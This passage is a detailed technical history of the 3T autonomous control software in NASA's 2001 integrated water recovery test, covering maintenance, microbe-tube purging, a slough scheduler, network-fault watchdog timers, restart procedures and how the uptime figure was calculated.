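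The survey measured general attitudes, and the water team's attitude changed after months of working with one system. But the team was risking bacteria that it could regrow in two weeks, whereas a crew would rely on the system for its own air and water.

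## Maintenance, repairs and changed goals in the water test

Once the water team let 3T run overnight with nobody in the building, most human work on the system moved to the daytime. Staff recalibrated sensors, replaced worn parts, changed the test configuration and rewrote the software's procedures. In their 2002 article, Schreckenghost and colleagues classify calibration and filter changes as "nominal" manual work and repairs as "off-nominal". Neither label fits the software changes, some of which were for a new experiment while others corrected procedures that no longer suited the equipment.

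### Recalibrating sensors

A pressure sensor produces a voltage, and a converter board turns the voltage into a whole number called a count. The skill manager then converts the count to a pressure with a linear equation:

value = *a* × count + *b*

Here *a* is the change in pressure that one count represents, and *b* corrects for the count at zero pressure. According to Bonasso and colleagues, the software had an equation like this for every sensor and for every command that could vary, such as a pump speed.

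As a sensor ages, the same pressure starts to produce a slightly different voltage. This changes the count, so the old equation gives the wrong pressure. An engineer can correct this by applying two known pressures, noting the counts and calculating new values for *a* and *b*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new sensor gives 200 counts at zero pressure and 1,700 counts at 60 pounds per square inch (psi). Each count represents 60 ÷ 1,500 = 0.04 psi, so pressure = 0.04 × count − 8. Some months later, the sensor gives 240 counts at zero and 1,840 at 60 psi. At a true pressure of 45 psi it gives 1,440 counts, which the old equation converts to 49.6 psi. If the automatic shutdown limit is 48 psi, the software shuts down a tube whose pressure is safe. The new equation, pressure = 0.0375 × count − 9, gives the correct 45 psi. Drift in the other direction would be more dangerous because the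 software could miss a pressure that was too high.

The equations were compiled into the skill manager, so engineers had to recompile and restart it after each correction. Each subsystem's skill manager ran on its own processor, so they had to stop only one subsystem. It was down for the few seconds the new code took to reconnect to the message server linking the parts of 3T.

Those few seconds cover only the restart, which was probably the shortest part of a calibration. Martin and colleagues report that the biological processor's pressure sensors needed calibrating about every three months, and that staff had to disconnect the processor from the downstream subsystems and put it in standby to calibrate them.

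These details help explain why Kortenkamp and colleagues wrote in 2001 that recalibration meant stopping the autonomy software. This was true of the water system, but only one skill manager stopped, and the other three subsystems stayed under automatic control.

### Replacing parts and rerouting the water

The evaporator's wick collected the salts that the evaporating water left behind, and it lasted about 45 days. When the condensed water became too conductive, engineers knew the wick was spent. They started a procedure to dry it out and then replaced it by hand.

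The designers had expected this kind of work. According to *Water Recovery of Reverse Osmosis Brine and Pretreated Urine* (1999), one aim of earlier tests on the evaporator was to make the best use of the wick. Bonasso and colleagues give a projection that the whole water system would use 250 pounds of filters, membranes and other consumables a year, compared with roughly 3,000 pounds for the one then planned for the space station. The new system would need fewer replacement parts, but people would still have to fit them.

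Before changing a wick, staff used the software's interface to mark the evaporator as unavailable, and the neighboring subsystems adjusted their flows. Reverse osmosis sent its brine to an overflow tank, and the system pumped it back to the evaporator's reservoir after the repair. If post-processing was unavailable, reverse osmosis and the evaporator sent their water back to the feed tank or down the drain, depending on what the test required. Staff still had to replace the part, but 3T saved them from resetting the surrounding valves and pumps themselves.

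Work on reverse osmosis was more disruptive because that subsystem drew water from the biological processor and supplied the other two. To replace its membranes, staff shut it down and put the subsystems connected to it in standby. The whole system also went into standby on its own if reverse osmosis stopped unexpectedly, for example when high pressure triggered an automatic shutdown.

First, post-processing stopped receiving water from reverse osmosis, so the evaporator pumped its stored condensate there instead. When the condensate tank was empty, post-processing had no incoming water and went into standby. The evaporator had no new brine, so it also went into standby after processing the brine it had left.

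Upstream, reverse osmosis was no longer drawing water from the biological processor's separator tank, so its water level began to rise. The software slowed the feed pump to compensate, but the level kept rising until the pump slowed to a stop, which left the biological processor in standby too.

None of this needed a central command, and it was probably safer for the microbes than the computer resets of 2000, which stopped every pump.

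Malin, Flores and colleagues report in *Using CONFIG for Simulation of Operation of Water Recovery Subsystems* that about 95 percent of the liquid normally circulated through the biological processor's loop, and only 5 percent went to reverse osmosis. If the loop's pump kept running, the microbes would still have had water moving past them. But the feed pump had to slow down in time, because the software shut down the biological processor if the tank became too full.

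### Test configurations and smaller beds

The water team's final paper, *Integrated Water Recovery System Test* (Campbell, Finger and colleagues, 2003), states that the overall objective was to produce potable water for at least six months. To do this, the team ran the system in a series of configurations, each representing a different load or way of operating.

| Waste load | Hours of operation per day | Destination of the evaporator's condensate |
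|---|---|---|
| Two people | 24 | Post-processing |
| Two people | 24 | Feed tank |
| Four people | 24 | Feed tank |
| Two people | 18 | Post-processing |
| Two people | 18 | Feed tank |

The water passed through three ion exchange beds in turn, and sending the condensate back to the feed tank reduced the load on them. Each configuration ran until the organic carbon in the water leaving the third bed exceeded a set limit, so substandard water was the planned end of each run and did not mean the controls had failed.

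The four-person and 18-hour configurations required the biological processor and reverse osmosis to work faster. Treating a day's water in 18 hours instead of 24, for example, requires working a third faster. In each cycle, when the water from reverse osmosis was most conductive, the system returned some of it to the feed tank for another pass.

The team started the first of five configurations in January 2001, expecting each to last 30 to 40 days. The beds worked so well that each configuration might have taken three months, or about fifteen months in total. The team therefore cut the beds to a third of their original size and restarted the first configuration in March. The last configuration ended on December 25.

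3T could not have identified this problem from its sensors, which would have shown the beds working well. The team changed the hardware because it wanted all five results in a reasonable time.

The 98.75 percent figure for unattended operation probably covers only the restarted test, with an average of about eight weeks for each configuration. The figure covers 282 days, and counting back from December 25 gives a start date of March 18.

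The figure probably also excludes planned maintenance. The 18-hour configurations left six hours a day for maintenance, and if the system was idle during those hours, two weeks on this schedule would have accounted for all 84 hours of recorded downtime. The figure therefore appears to measure how rarely the system was down when it should have been running, and is a poor guide to how much work people did on the system.

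### Finding how often to clean the membranes

A reverse osmosis cycle took about four and a half hours. At the start of the test, the software sloughed the membranes every eight cycles, or 36 hours. Later, water quality tended to drop toward the end of the last two cycles before a slough, which suggested that the membranes needed cleaning more often. After more than a week and a half of trials, the team settled on sloughing them every four cycles, or 18 hours.

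The slow process limited how quickly the team could run trials. Ten and a half days contain only seven 36-hour intervals, so they had few chances to compare settings.

The reverse osmosis engineer needed to compare the water quality with the number of sloughs, but a slough took no more than four minutes and the logs recorded the system every five. Even a four-minute slough would fall between two entries about one time in five. The engineer could have searched through days of the sequencer's own records, but the software team instead added a detector that used the live data, which arrived every 15 seconds. When the detector found the recirculation pump running backward at a third of its normal speed, the sign of a slough, it marked the next log entry.

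The team also had to revise the interval of four cycles, as often as once a month, after fitting a new membrane or when a different configuration changed how much water the system recycled. People continued to set the number of cycles between sloughs, and the software counted them and carried out each slough.

### Editing procedures while the system ran

Calibrating a sensor required a restart, but engineers could change the sequencer's procedures while the system was running. The sequencer made a new working copy of a procedure from a library whenever it needed one, so if an engineer saved a revised version in the library, the sequencer would use it the next time that task came up. Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues (2005), in *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems*, note that other sequencers had similar capabilities.

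Procedures could grow considerably, as the one for the condensate pump did. The pump was originally meant to keep water flowing to post-processing by sending condensate whenever reverse osmosis was not sending water. This took two methods for the evaporator alone.

Connecting the evaporator to the rest of the system created more states to handle. The pump also had to run when its tank was full, to prevent an overflow. It had to stop sending condensate to post-processing if the water coming out was too conductive. The response to a full tank had to change again for configurations that returned condensate to the feed tank. The engineers rewrote the two original methods and added five more.

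The team needed some of those additions for the experiments it chose, but any working system would have needed others, such as overflow prevention. The count of seven methods therefore better reflects how complicated the integrated system became than how many mistakes the first version contained.

The organic carbon calculation is a clearer case of a design that stopped working well. Post-processing used an average to decide whether its water was good enough to keep. The average took account of how much water had entered the product tank at each level of contamination, in effect:

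average = (*c*₁*V*₁ + *c*₂*V*₂ + …) ÷ (*V*₁ + *V*₂ + …)

where each *c* is a reading of organic carbon and each *V* is the volume collected at that reading. The software obtained the volume from a scale that weighed the tank.

When a reading was too high, the system sent the water back to the feed tank. Nothing then entered the product tank, so the average stopped changing. This mattered little early in the test, when high readings were brief. As the wicks and membranes wore out, high readings became more frequent and lasted longer, and the average became less accurate.

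Updating the average required calculating how much water would have entered the tank from the flows leaving reverse osmosis and the evaporator. The post-processing skills could not read the reverse osmosis flow because the reverse osmosis skills ran in a different computer rack. The sequencer could read all the measurements, so engineers wrote a new procedure in which it did the calculation while the system was rejecting water. When the average fell below the allowed level, the sequencer directed water to the product tank again and passed its updated values to the post-processing skills, which resumed the calculation.

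The software team tested new procedures in its own laboratory with simulated skills before installing them in the running system. After the first month, the team put the control code under configuration control, a formal process for approving changes. From then on, it discussed every such change with the water team at a weekly meeting before making it. Bonasso and colleagues report that the water team appreciated how quickly approved changes appeared.

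The review gave people who knew the water equipment a chance to object, but some errors are hard to find by discussion. Malin and colleagues describe a hypothetical designer who checks that the software opens a valve to fill a tank but forgets a second valve on the same pipe. The second valve is normally open, so the procedure works unless an earlier command has closed it. The mistake might go unnoticed until the tank is nearly empty and equipment that depends on it fails. Their answer was to connect the control software to a simulation of the hardware, an approach that in earlier work had exposed faults missed by thorough conventional testing. They built such a simulation of the biological processor.

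Martin and colleagues concluded from their work on the water system that designers can never foresee every procedure people will need. They recommended a way of adding procedures after deployment, ideally without taking the system offline.

### Gradual wear

Over twelve months, pressure sensors, flow meters, a dew point sensor, the evaporator's blower and the main reverse osmosis feed pump slowly deteriorated. The feed pump's failure stopped the test. The other problems were harder to identify because the symptoms came and went. The engineers had few tools for recording intermittent faults, so each time they had to add code to trace the problem and then study the results.

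Wear also made the time limits that the software used to detect failures less reliable. The oxygen concentrator in post-processing normally took a minute and a half to reach operating speed, and the evaporator's heaters took five minutes to warm the air. When the software reported a failure after one of these long waits, the device was often still working but taking several seconds longer than before. The engineers became good at recognizing this "activation drift".

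A longer time limit would stop the false reports, but it would also make the software slower to detect a real failure. Engineers who extended the limit repeatedly could hide the decline of a device that needed replacing, so somebody had to judge whether a few extra seconds were harmless.

Schreckenghost and colleagues argue in their 2004 paper that people need to follow slow changes in performance to adjust the controls and anticipate failures. For a later test of post-processing, they developed a daily record that included power use, the highest and lowest organic carbon readings, and the change in how much material the ion exchange beds had absorbed. They warn that these trends are hard to interpret when subsystems affect one another. In the 2001 test, for instance, a drop in water quality could have been caused by an aging membrane or by a configuration with a heavier load.

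### Limits of autonomy and ordinary experimental work

Changing the bed size and switching between configurations were ordinary experimental work. The software was meant to operate the equipment, but the researchers had to decide what they wanted to learn from it, and they would have had to do so even with a much more capable controller.

Replacing wicks and membranes was ordinary maintenance. 3T could not run the system indefinitely without people to do this work, but it was not designed to handle parts. Simpler control software would probably not have removed the work either. Jones reports high failure rates, difficult maintenance and considerable human effort on the space station, even in normal operation. Calibration was also partly maintenance, although software that could detect when a sensor needed calibrating would have taken over some of the judgment.

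The slough interval, the time limits and the organic carbon average are stronger evidence of limited autonomy. In these cases 3T already controlled the relevant equipment and had most of the necessary readings, but it had no way to detect that an old setting or calculation no longer suited the system, or to find a better one.

Kortenkamp and colleagues wrote in 2001 that "the system fails" when it meets a situation nobody has coded for, or when operators want different behavior, and that people must then add what is missing. Two years later, Bonasso and Kortenkamp presented the ease of making such additions as one of the software's advantages, emphasizing that people could make them without stopping the test. Both descriptions are fair, but neither publication gives the programming hours, which would show how heavy the burden was.

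The 2001 paper proposes machine learning as a remedy. Learning could revise the warning patterns that programmers had written by hand, or update a model of a filter that was clogging faster than expected. The paper says that any such adjustment must stay within guaranteed safety margins and that people must be able to inspect and instruct the software. It leaves open when learning should be switched on or off.

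Learning would not necessarily have made the slough trials faster, because the software would still have had to wait through the same 18- and 36-hour intervals. Some trials would also have produced worse water. The laboratory could accept that because the system could send bad water back for another pass, but a crew with small reserves might not want its controller to experiment. Kortenkamp and colleagues tried their learning methods on a simplified simulation of a whole habitat, in which the main task was to divide a limited supply of energy among the air, water and food systems. The simulation did not include sensor drift or worn membranes, so the experiments did not test whether learning could have handled the adjustments that people made in the water laboratory.

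## Clogged microbe tubes and manual purging

The biological water processor needed more and more attention during the 2001 water test because bacteria kept growing on the inner walls of its eight coiled tubes. By about midway through the test, staff were struggling to keep the tubes clear. They first cleared them by hand, then had to stop 3T from interrupting them, and finally gave most of the job to the software.

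Schreckenghost and colleagues cite these clogs as an example of the surprising behavior of biological systems. The designers did anticipate high pressure in a tube, and 3T protected the equipment by automatically shutting off the tube's pumps. But this left the blockage in place and cut off the bacteria behind it from their feed.

### How one clog affected the other tubes

The tubes were narrow because the designers wanted a reactor that would work in space. The bacteria need a lot of oxygen, and in weightlessness air does not bubble up through a tank of water. *Development of a Gravity Independent Nitrification Biological Water Processor* (Campbell, Vega and colleagues, 2003) describes a reactor that instead carries gas and liquid together through tubes. *Membrane Bioreactor for the Treatment of Simulated Wastewater* (Morse, Jackson and colleagues, 2002) reports that the tubes at Johnson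 had an inside diameter of an eighth of an inch, about 3.2 millimeters, and were each 200 feet long, though Bonasso and colleagues give the length as 300 feet.

In a tube this narrow, even a thin film of bacteria greatly raises the pressure needed to maintain a given flow. When water flows smoothly through a round tube, that pressure is proportional to 1 ÷ *d*⁴, where *d* is the diameter. A film half a millimeter thick would shrink the opening from 3.2 to 2.2 millimeters, and the same flow would need about four and a half times the pressure. That thickness is hypothetical, and a mixture of air and water would not follow the formula exactly, but the calculation shows why the pressure could climb quickly as the film matured.

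When one of the eight tubes clogged, more water flowed through the other seven. If the total flow stayed the same, each open tube carried 14 percent more water, and a second clog would have raised that to 33 percent. The extra flow increased the pressure in the open tubes, which could shear healthy film from their walls.

With less film, the reactor converted less ammonia, which left the packed bed short of the nitrites and nitrates it needed. Morse and colleagues add that ammonia left in the water shortens the life of the reverse osmosis unit.

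### Purging by hand

To clear a tube, laboratory staff turned its airflow up to the maximum for several minutes, until the pressure fell to normal. The air stripped off the excess film, much as reversed water flow cleaned the reverse osmosis membranes. Staff still lost some bacteria this way, but from one tube at a time and before it blocked.

The film kept growing back, and the tubes needed sloughing more and more often, until staff had to come in at night and on weekends. Several times they forgot a tube or got to it late, and it clogged. A clogged tube sent more water through the others, which could make the next sloughing more urgent.

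By this time the water team had officially accepted running the system unattended at night. The 98.75 percent figure for unattended operation is based only on downtime, so it excludes these visits.

### The purge flag

Purging also conflicted with 3T because it often lowered the pressure enough to trigger a separate automatic shutdown for low pressure. Bonasso and colleagues do not explain the drop, but a plug of film suddenly giving way or a valve being opened to release pressure could have caused it.

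In normal operation, low pressure might mean that a pump had failed or a tube was leaking, so a shutdown made sense. During a purge it was usually a side effect of the work. The control engineers therefore changed the shutdown procedure to take account of what the staff were doing:

1. Before purging, a staff member selected "Purge By Staff" on the main display.
2. This set a flag in the sequencer's memory and started a twenty-minute timer.
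3. If the pressure fell too low, the shutdown procedure checked for the flag. If it found one, it issued the usual warning but took no action. Otherwise it shut the equipment down as before.
4. After twenty minutes, the timer removed the flag and the shutdown worked normally again.

With this small change, 3T still monitored the pressure and controlled the rest of the water system, and staff could purge a tube without taking the biological processor off automatic control. The timer turned the shutdown back on if staff forgot to do so. Without it, a forgotten flag could have left the shutdown disabled all night in an empty building.

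### Faults and overruns during a purge

Bonasso and colleagues do not report a real fault during a purge, but we can infer from the design roughly what would have happened.

Suppose a pump fails five minutes after someone sets the flag. The pressure drops and 3T issues a warning, but the person purging the tube has probably come to expect that warning and may ignore it. The software takes no action for the remaining fifteen minutes. If the pressure is still low when the timer removes the flag, the shutdown takes effect.

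A fifteen-minute delay was far too short to kill the bacteria. A leak might have been messier, but someone working beside the tubes had a good chance of seeing it. The greater risk was a fault in a tube nobody was watching. Bonasso and colleagues describe a single purging flag for all the tubes, so while someone worked on tube 2, a low reading from tube 6 would apparently have produced only a warning.

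The protection was also weaker if the person finished early. After an eight-minute purge, for example, the shutdown would have stayed disabled for another twelve minutes, perhaps with nobody in the room. A button to end the purge would have re-enabled the shutdown immediately, but the published description does not mention one.

If the work overran, the timer still removed the flag. Low pressure could then shut the equipment down in the middle of a purge, which was the original problem. Such a shutdown was inconvenient but fairly safe. It could easily have happened when staff had several tubes to clear, because clearing all eight at five minutes each would take forty minutes, twice the time allowed.

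The staff could presumably have set the flag again, but this would have given them more time only if the code also restarted the timer. Suppose someone set the flag at noon and again at 12:15. If the first timer was still running, it would have removed the flag at 12:20, although the person expected it to stay until 12:35. Bonasso and colleagues do not say how their code handled this.

The pressure readings could cause a similar problem. Because the tubes shared one sensor, the readings lagged by a few minutes. If a purge ended just before the timer did, the software might have used an old, low reading and shut the equipment down unnecessarily.

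Some of the same engineers later planned to replace fixed periods like this one. In *Helping Humans*, Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues (2003) proposed suspending automatic responses for as long as the manual work lasted. Their prototype did not yet do this, but it could track whether a person had started a task, finished it or run out of time. Where possible, it used the effects of the work that showed up in the control data. Otherwise it used weaker evidence, such as the person's location or schedule.

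The return of normal pressure would be the obvious sign that a purge was finished, but software that relied on it might mistake a leak for an unfinished purge, since both keep the pressure low. It would then leave the shutdown disabled when it was most needed. Even a system that tracked the work closely would need a time limit, after which it would either ask the person to confirm that the purge was still under way or restore the shutdown.

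### The slough scheduler

The flag let people purge the tubes without interruption, but it did not reduce the number of purges. Soon the staff could not keep up. The engineer responsible for the biological processor asked the control team whether the top tier of 3T could help.

The control engineers considered this "a simple scheduling problem". Once an hour, their new scheduler compared the pressure in each tube with the maximum allowed for that tube. It ranked the tubes by that difference and by the time since each tube's last slough. It then called a new procedure that raised the airflow for a set period, as the staff had been doing by hand.

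Bonasso and colleagues do not say how the scheduler combined the two criteria. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that the scheduler sloughed one tube at each check, choosing the tube closest to its limit and breaking ties by the time since the last slough.

| Tube | Pressure (psi) | Limit (psi) | Margin (psi) | Hours since last slough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 24 | 3 | 5 |
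| B | 19 | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 23 | 24 | 1 | 3 |

Tube C has the highest pressure, but B is just as close to its own limit and has waited longer, so the scheduler sloughs B first. Suppose this lowers B's pressure to 14 psi, while the pressure in A and C rises by 0.5 psi over the next hour. C is then only 0.5 psi below its limit, so the scheduler sloughs it next. If that lowers C to 18 psi, A is closest to its limit an hour later, and the scheduler sloughs it third.

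The software scheduled when to slough each tube, but the staff still decided how much pressure a tube could safely take and could change its limit through the scheduler's display. If they had lowered A's limit to 21 psi before the first check, A would have had no margin left and would have been sloughed first.

The water engineers also wanted to watch the first automatic sloughs, so the sequencer sent a message whenever one happened. The message appeared on the display and in the logs, and staff could receive it by email.

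By the end of the last test configuration, 3T was sloughing one tube an hour, day and night, so each tube was sloughed every eight hours on average. At five minutes per slough, the work would have taken a person only two hours a day, but those two hours would have been spread across every shift. Bonasso and colleagues believe the biological processor would not have remained viable in the second half of the test without the scheduler. Their view is plausible given how the manual work was going, although the water team could have brought back its night shift.

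They call the scheduler "the best AI win" of the project and say that the request for it validated the need for AI in the test. The request is good evidence that automation was useful and that the water engineers had come to trust 3T enough to ask for more of it. It is weaker evidence for advanced planning, because sorting eight tubes once an hour does not require a planner that reasons about distant goals. A much simpler controller of the kind Jones favors could probably have done it. The equipment could already produce the burst of air but lacked a procedure for using it and a rule for when to do so.

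### When air was not enough

The scheduler removed people from the task only temporarily. Late in the test, air bursts stopped lowering the pressure in a few tubes. Staff periodically had to clean a filter in the reactor and release pressure through hand-operated valves along the tubes. Martin and colleagues describe the automatic slough as "only partially effective" and note that a person eventually had to do it manually. Their later permission system could suspend the same pressure shutdowns while someone did this work.

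These jobs were harder to automate than the original purging. 3T could raise the airflow, but it could not clean a filter or turn a manual valve. More frequent sloughing might not have helped either, because the remaining blockages had resisted the air. The scheduler was also already at full capacity if it could treat only one tube at each hourly check.

Researchers outside the software team thought the reactor itself was the problem. Morse and colleagues, including Karen Pickering of the water project, complained of its low ammonia conversion and "high operational maintenance requirements" and set out to find a replacement.

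Results from a smaller copy of the system were more encouraging. Texas Tech University ran a one-twentieth-scale version with a tubular reactor for 18 months, as described in *Performance of a Small Scale Biological Water Recovery System* (Muirhead, Rector and colleagues, 2003). Its performance improved with time, and by the end it ran steadily with only minor manual adjustments. But it treated just one liter of waste a day, and the full-sized reactor may not have run as steadily. *Incorporation of a Membrane-Aerated Bioreactor in a Water Recovery System* (McLamore, Morse and colleagues, 2004) reports that the tubular reactors at both Johnson and Texas Tech had trouble staying efficient without a lot of maintenance.

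McLamore and colleagues tested a reactor that supplied oxygen to the bacteria through a membrane instead of sending air down the tubes with the water. It converted 55 to 61 percent of the ammonium, above the 50 percent target. They also hoped it would take less astronaut time, but the conversion figures do not show whether it did. *Results of the Alternative Water Processor Test* describes a later NASA test, from June 2013 to April 2014, that used four membrane-aerated reactors.

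## Software faults, network failures and safe states

Pressure usually rose before a microbe tube clogged, which gave staff some warning, but network faults gave none. Twice, these faults left pumps running overnight without working control software, which damaged parts that people then had to repair or replace.

### How one bad packet stopped the whole system

The parts of 3T exchanged data through a message server, a program that receives messages from one part and passes them on to others. About every six weeks, Bonasso and colleagues report, the network produced a faulty packet (a small block of data), and the failure spread in steps:

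1. The bad data halted the sequencer, which stopped reading its messages.
2. Unread messages piled up in the server.
3. After about an hour, the server crashed.
4. The crash brought down every program connected to the server, including the skill managers and the displays that logged data.
5. The control boards held the last commands they had received, so the pumps and valves stayed at their last settings.

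Cognizant failure could not help because it relies on a lower tier reporting a problem to a higher tier that can respond, and the higher tier had failed. At least some of the automatic shutdowns, such as the low-pressure shutdown that engineers modified for purging, were sequencer procedures, so they must also have stopped working.

The displays were little help either. At first they showed only readings from the skill managers, which kept running for about an hour after the sequencer halted, so someone checking during that hour could have seen fresh, normal-looking data. Logging stopped when the server crashed, so the logs would have ended before the worst of the damage.

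Bonasso and colleagues write that the failure "inevitably" came between the last check at about 11 p.m. and the staff's arrival six hours later. If bad packets had arrived at random, a quarter of them would have fallen in that gap, and the chance of eight in a row doing so would be about 1 in 65,000. The cause may have been something that happened on the network every night, such as an automatic backup. Or perhaps bad packets also arrived during the day, but someone in the laboratory restarted the sequencer before the server crashed, and the team remembered the nights when nobody did.

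### Air in the beds and membranes

In one of the damaging failures, the software crashed while the evaporator's condensate pump was running. The pump emptied the condensate tank and then pushed air into the ion exchange beds in post-processing. The team had to shut down the equipment and repack the beds by hand.

A sequencer procedure normally controlled when this pump ran, so the pump may have been without control from the time the sequencer halted, about an hour before the skill managers crashed.

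In the other failure, the software had been adjusting the water level in the biological processor's separator tank, and the feed pump was running slower than usual. That was harmless as long as the software could speed the pump up again. When the skill managers crashed, the pump stayed at the low speed while the reverse osmosis system kept drawing water from the tank. The tank ran dry, and the system pulled air into its membranes at high pressure, which ruined them.

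The software normally checked that the tank held enough water for reverse osmosis, but that check had stopped as well. A level switch wired directly to the pump might have prevented the damage, because it would not have depended on the software.

The bed failure must have happened after the evaporator joined the system in December 2000, and the engineers installed a remedy soon after the test restarted in March 2001. At one bad packet every six weeks, there would have been only two or three in that period. If both damaging failures happened then, most of the bad packets caused serious damage.

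Bonasso and colleagues list network problems among the things "outside of our control". But Freed and colleagues, who include Bonasso and Kortenkamp, point out that software fails because of design errors that testing missed, not because it wears out. Even if the team could not prevent bad packets, it could have written the sequencer to discard them, the server to delete old messages, or the skill managers to keep running after a server crash.

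### The watchdog timer

The engineers gave each skill manager a watchdog timer that measured the time since the sequencer had last communicated with that manager. If more than five minutes passed, the skill manager put its own subsystem into a protected state, without needing instructions from the sequencer or the other skill managers.

The safe state depended on the equipment. The evaporator turned off its heaters and condensate pump, so it could not overheat or push air into the beds. The biological processor disconnected itself from the other subsystems and turned off the pumps that moved water in and out. Bonasso and colleagues do not list its recirculation pump among those that stopped. If that pump kept running, water would have continued to flow past the bacteria, whereas a complete shutdown would have stopped it.

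The following timeline compares a fault at midnight with and without the watchdog. It assumes, with invented numbers, that the separator tank holds 3 liters, the feed pump is stuck at 80 milliliters a minute and reverse osmosis draws 100 milliliters a minute. The tank therefore loses 20 milliliters a minute and empties in two and a half hours.

| Time | Without the watchdog | With the watchdog |
|---|---|---|
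| Midnight | A bad packet halts the sequencer | A bad packet halts the sequencer |
| 12:05 a.m. | The skill managers keep running and the displays look normal | Each skill manager puts its subsystem into a protected state |
| About 1:00 a.m. | The server and skill managers crash, and the pumps keep their last settings | The server may still crash, but the last settings are now safe ones |
| 3:30 a.m. | The separator tank is empty and air enters the membranes | The system is idle |
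| 5:00 a.m. | Staff arrive to find ruined membranes | Staff arrive to find an idle, undamaged system |

The control boards held the last command they received, which had caused the damage. With the watchdog, this behavior became useful because once a skill manager had turned a pump off, the pump stayed off even if the skill manager later crashed.

Bonasso and colleagues do not explain why they chose five minutes. A much shorter limit might have stopped the equipment whenever the sequencer or network was briefly slow, with a restart needed after each false alarm, while a much longer one would have given a tank more time to run dry. Five minutes was well short of the hour the server took to crash, so the skill managers could act while they were still running.

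The watchdog also gave people better warning of faults. When contact with the sequencer failed, the biological processor's skill manager sent a message to the displays, where users could see how long the tiers had been out of contact. The event also went into a timestamped error log, so engineers could look up what had happened just before it. But somebody still had to look at a display, so an overnight fault could go unnoticed until morning.

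According to Bonasso and colleagues, the timers protected the system from network failures for the rest of the test. The bad packets apparently continued, so people still had to restart the system, but they no longer had to repack beds or replace membranes because of them.

A watchdog timer detects only that signals have stopped. If the sequencer had treated corrupted data as valid and continued to issue commands, the timer would have kept resetting. The timer also needed a working computer, so it could not have kept the feed pumps running during the computer resets that the failing power supply caused in 2000.

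### Keeping failures from spreading

The developers' later designs tried to limit how far a failure could spread. In 2005, Biswas and colleagues listed requirements for future life support controls, including that the system should detect and isolate faults before they cascade and that engineers should be able to stop one subsystem without interrupting the rest.

*A Dynamically Reconfigurable Software Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support* (Bonasso and Martin, 2005) proposes software that could adapt to a failed component with as little shutdown as possible. *Distributed, Embedded Control for Life Support Development* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Kowing, 2007) describes a rebuilt 3T in which small controllers inside the equipment replaced the large computer racks. If one controller failed, its control code could move automatically to another. The team also replaced message passing with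 CORBA, a standard that lets programs on different computers call one another's functions.

They write that the new design "dramatically decreases the downtime" caused by component failures. The water test had only 84 hours of recorded downtime in about nine months, so there was little to reduce. Preventing damage may have been the greater benefit, since one overnight failure could ruin a set of membranes.

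The new version controlled a wastewater distiller during a long readiness test. Bonasso reports in *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing* that the distiller ran autonomously and continuously, but people could still intervene in any part of it.

Jones, who favors simple controllers, would probably draw a different lesson, and the network failures support that view fairly well. A fault in the sequencer disabled low-level controllers that could otherwise have kept working, and the fix was a simple timer in the lowest tier. But a simple controller could also have crashed and left a pump running. The most important factor was whether each subsystem could protect itself when the software above it failed.

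### Restarting after a halt

Besides bad packets, five or six power losses and about twenty-five hardware failures stopped the system, and these losses and failures together required roughly one restart every two weeks.

A power failure left the equipment in a different state from a software crash. The valves stayed where they were, but all the pumps stopped. This was safer for the membranes and beds than a crash. The main danger was to the bacteria, which staff had learned to revive after an overnight stoppage.

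At first, people could restart each subsystem only after working out what it had been doing, so the engineers wrote a procedure that saved the state of the whole system every thirty seconds. After a halt, the sequencer used the last saved state to determine how to resume.

Suppose reverse osmosis had stopped twenty minutes into its second processing phase, in which it concentrates the remaining water into brine. As Bonasso and colleagues describe it, the sequencer would:

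1. read from the saved state that the phase had been running for twenty minutes;
2. check the valves and move any that were in the wrong position;
3. check that all the pumps needed for the phase were on;
4. set the phase timer to twenty minutes;
5. resume monitoring the phase.

If the timer had restarted from zero, the brine would have concentrated for twenty minutes longer than intended. Restarting the whole cycle could have wasted up to four and a half hours of processing.

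Two existing features of 3T made this possible. Its basic procedures checked a valve or pump before sending it a command, so they did not rely entirely on the saved state. The sequencer also skipped any step whose goal the system had already met. After a power failure, for example, it could leave the valves as they were and turn on only the pumps.

These checks could correct small errors in the saved state. A valve took three or four seconds to turn, so it could easily have moved after the last save, but the sequencer would read its actual position before acting. Hand-operated valves were a greater risk because they usually had no sensors. If someone closed one during a repair and forgot to reopen it, the saved state would not show the change and the sequencer could not detect it.

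The saved state shortened restarts, but someone still had to be in the laboratory to perform them because the engineers could not send commands from outside. Bonasso and colleagues recall several occasions when restarting a subsystem from home or the office would have been convenient.

### Memory leaks

The software also had faults that appeared only after weeks of continuous running. 3T's designers had built it for robots that never ran for more than a few hours at a time. In the water laboratory, the team found memory leaks in the skill managers, the sequencer and programs that used the message server.

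A small memory leak can easily go unnoticed in a short test. The skill managers sent out their readings every 15 seconds. If a program on that schedule failed to release 100 bytes each time, it would lose only about 96 kilobytes in a four-hour robot test. Over a day it would lose 576 kilobytes, and with 24 megabytes to spare, it would run out in about six weeks.

Bonasso and colleagues recommend measuring a program's memory use for several days before installing it. In this example, the program would leak only about 1.7 megabytes in three days, far too little to cause a failure, but a meter would show the steady rise.

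They do not report how often leaks stopped a program or forced a restart. The engineers had good reason to fix the leaks, but it is unclear how much of the later human work the leaks caused. The leaks do show that a program can pass every test of what it does and still fail after running for a long time.

Freed and colleagues argue that long use gives developers time to find such bugs, and the leaks are a good example. But every major change can introduce new ones. In 2004, Schreckenghost and colleagues expected that people would have to keep adjusting control software during long missions as they discovered errors and as computers and networks deteriorated.

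### What 98.75 percent measures

The 98.75 percent figure, or 6,684 of 6,768 hours, does not match Bonasso and colleagues' statement that downtime averaged about six hours a month. Losing 84 hours over 282 days works out to about nine hours a month.

They may have divided the 84 hours by the whole period of unattended operation, about fourteen and a half months from February 2001 to mid-April 2002, which gives just under six hours a month. But if the system lost only 84 hours in all that time, it ran for 99.2 percent of it. The difference is small, and either figure is impressive for experimental equipment, but they cannot both describe the same period.

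The developers' 2003 article says the software "ran unattended" 98.75 percent of the time, while the 2002 article by Schreckenghost and colleagues says it "operated continuously" for that share. "Operated continuously" is more accurate because the calculation subtracts only downtime.

What the team counted as downtime is less clear. Six or seven bad packets would have arrived in 282 days. If each one left the system in a protected state for five hours overnight, they would account for 30 to 35 of the 84 hours, leaving about 50 for the other halts. If most of the roughly thirty hardware and power failures also fell in this period, they could have averaged less than two hours each.

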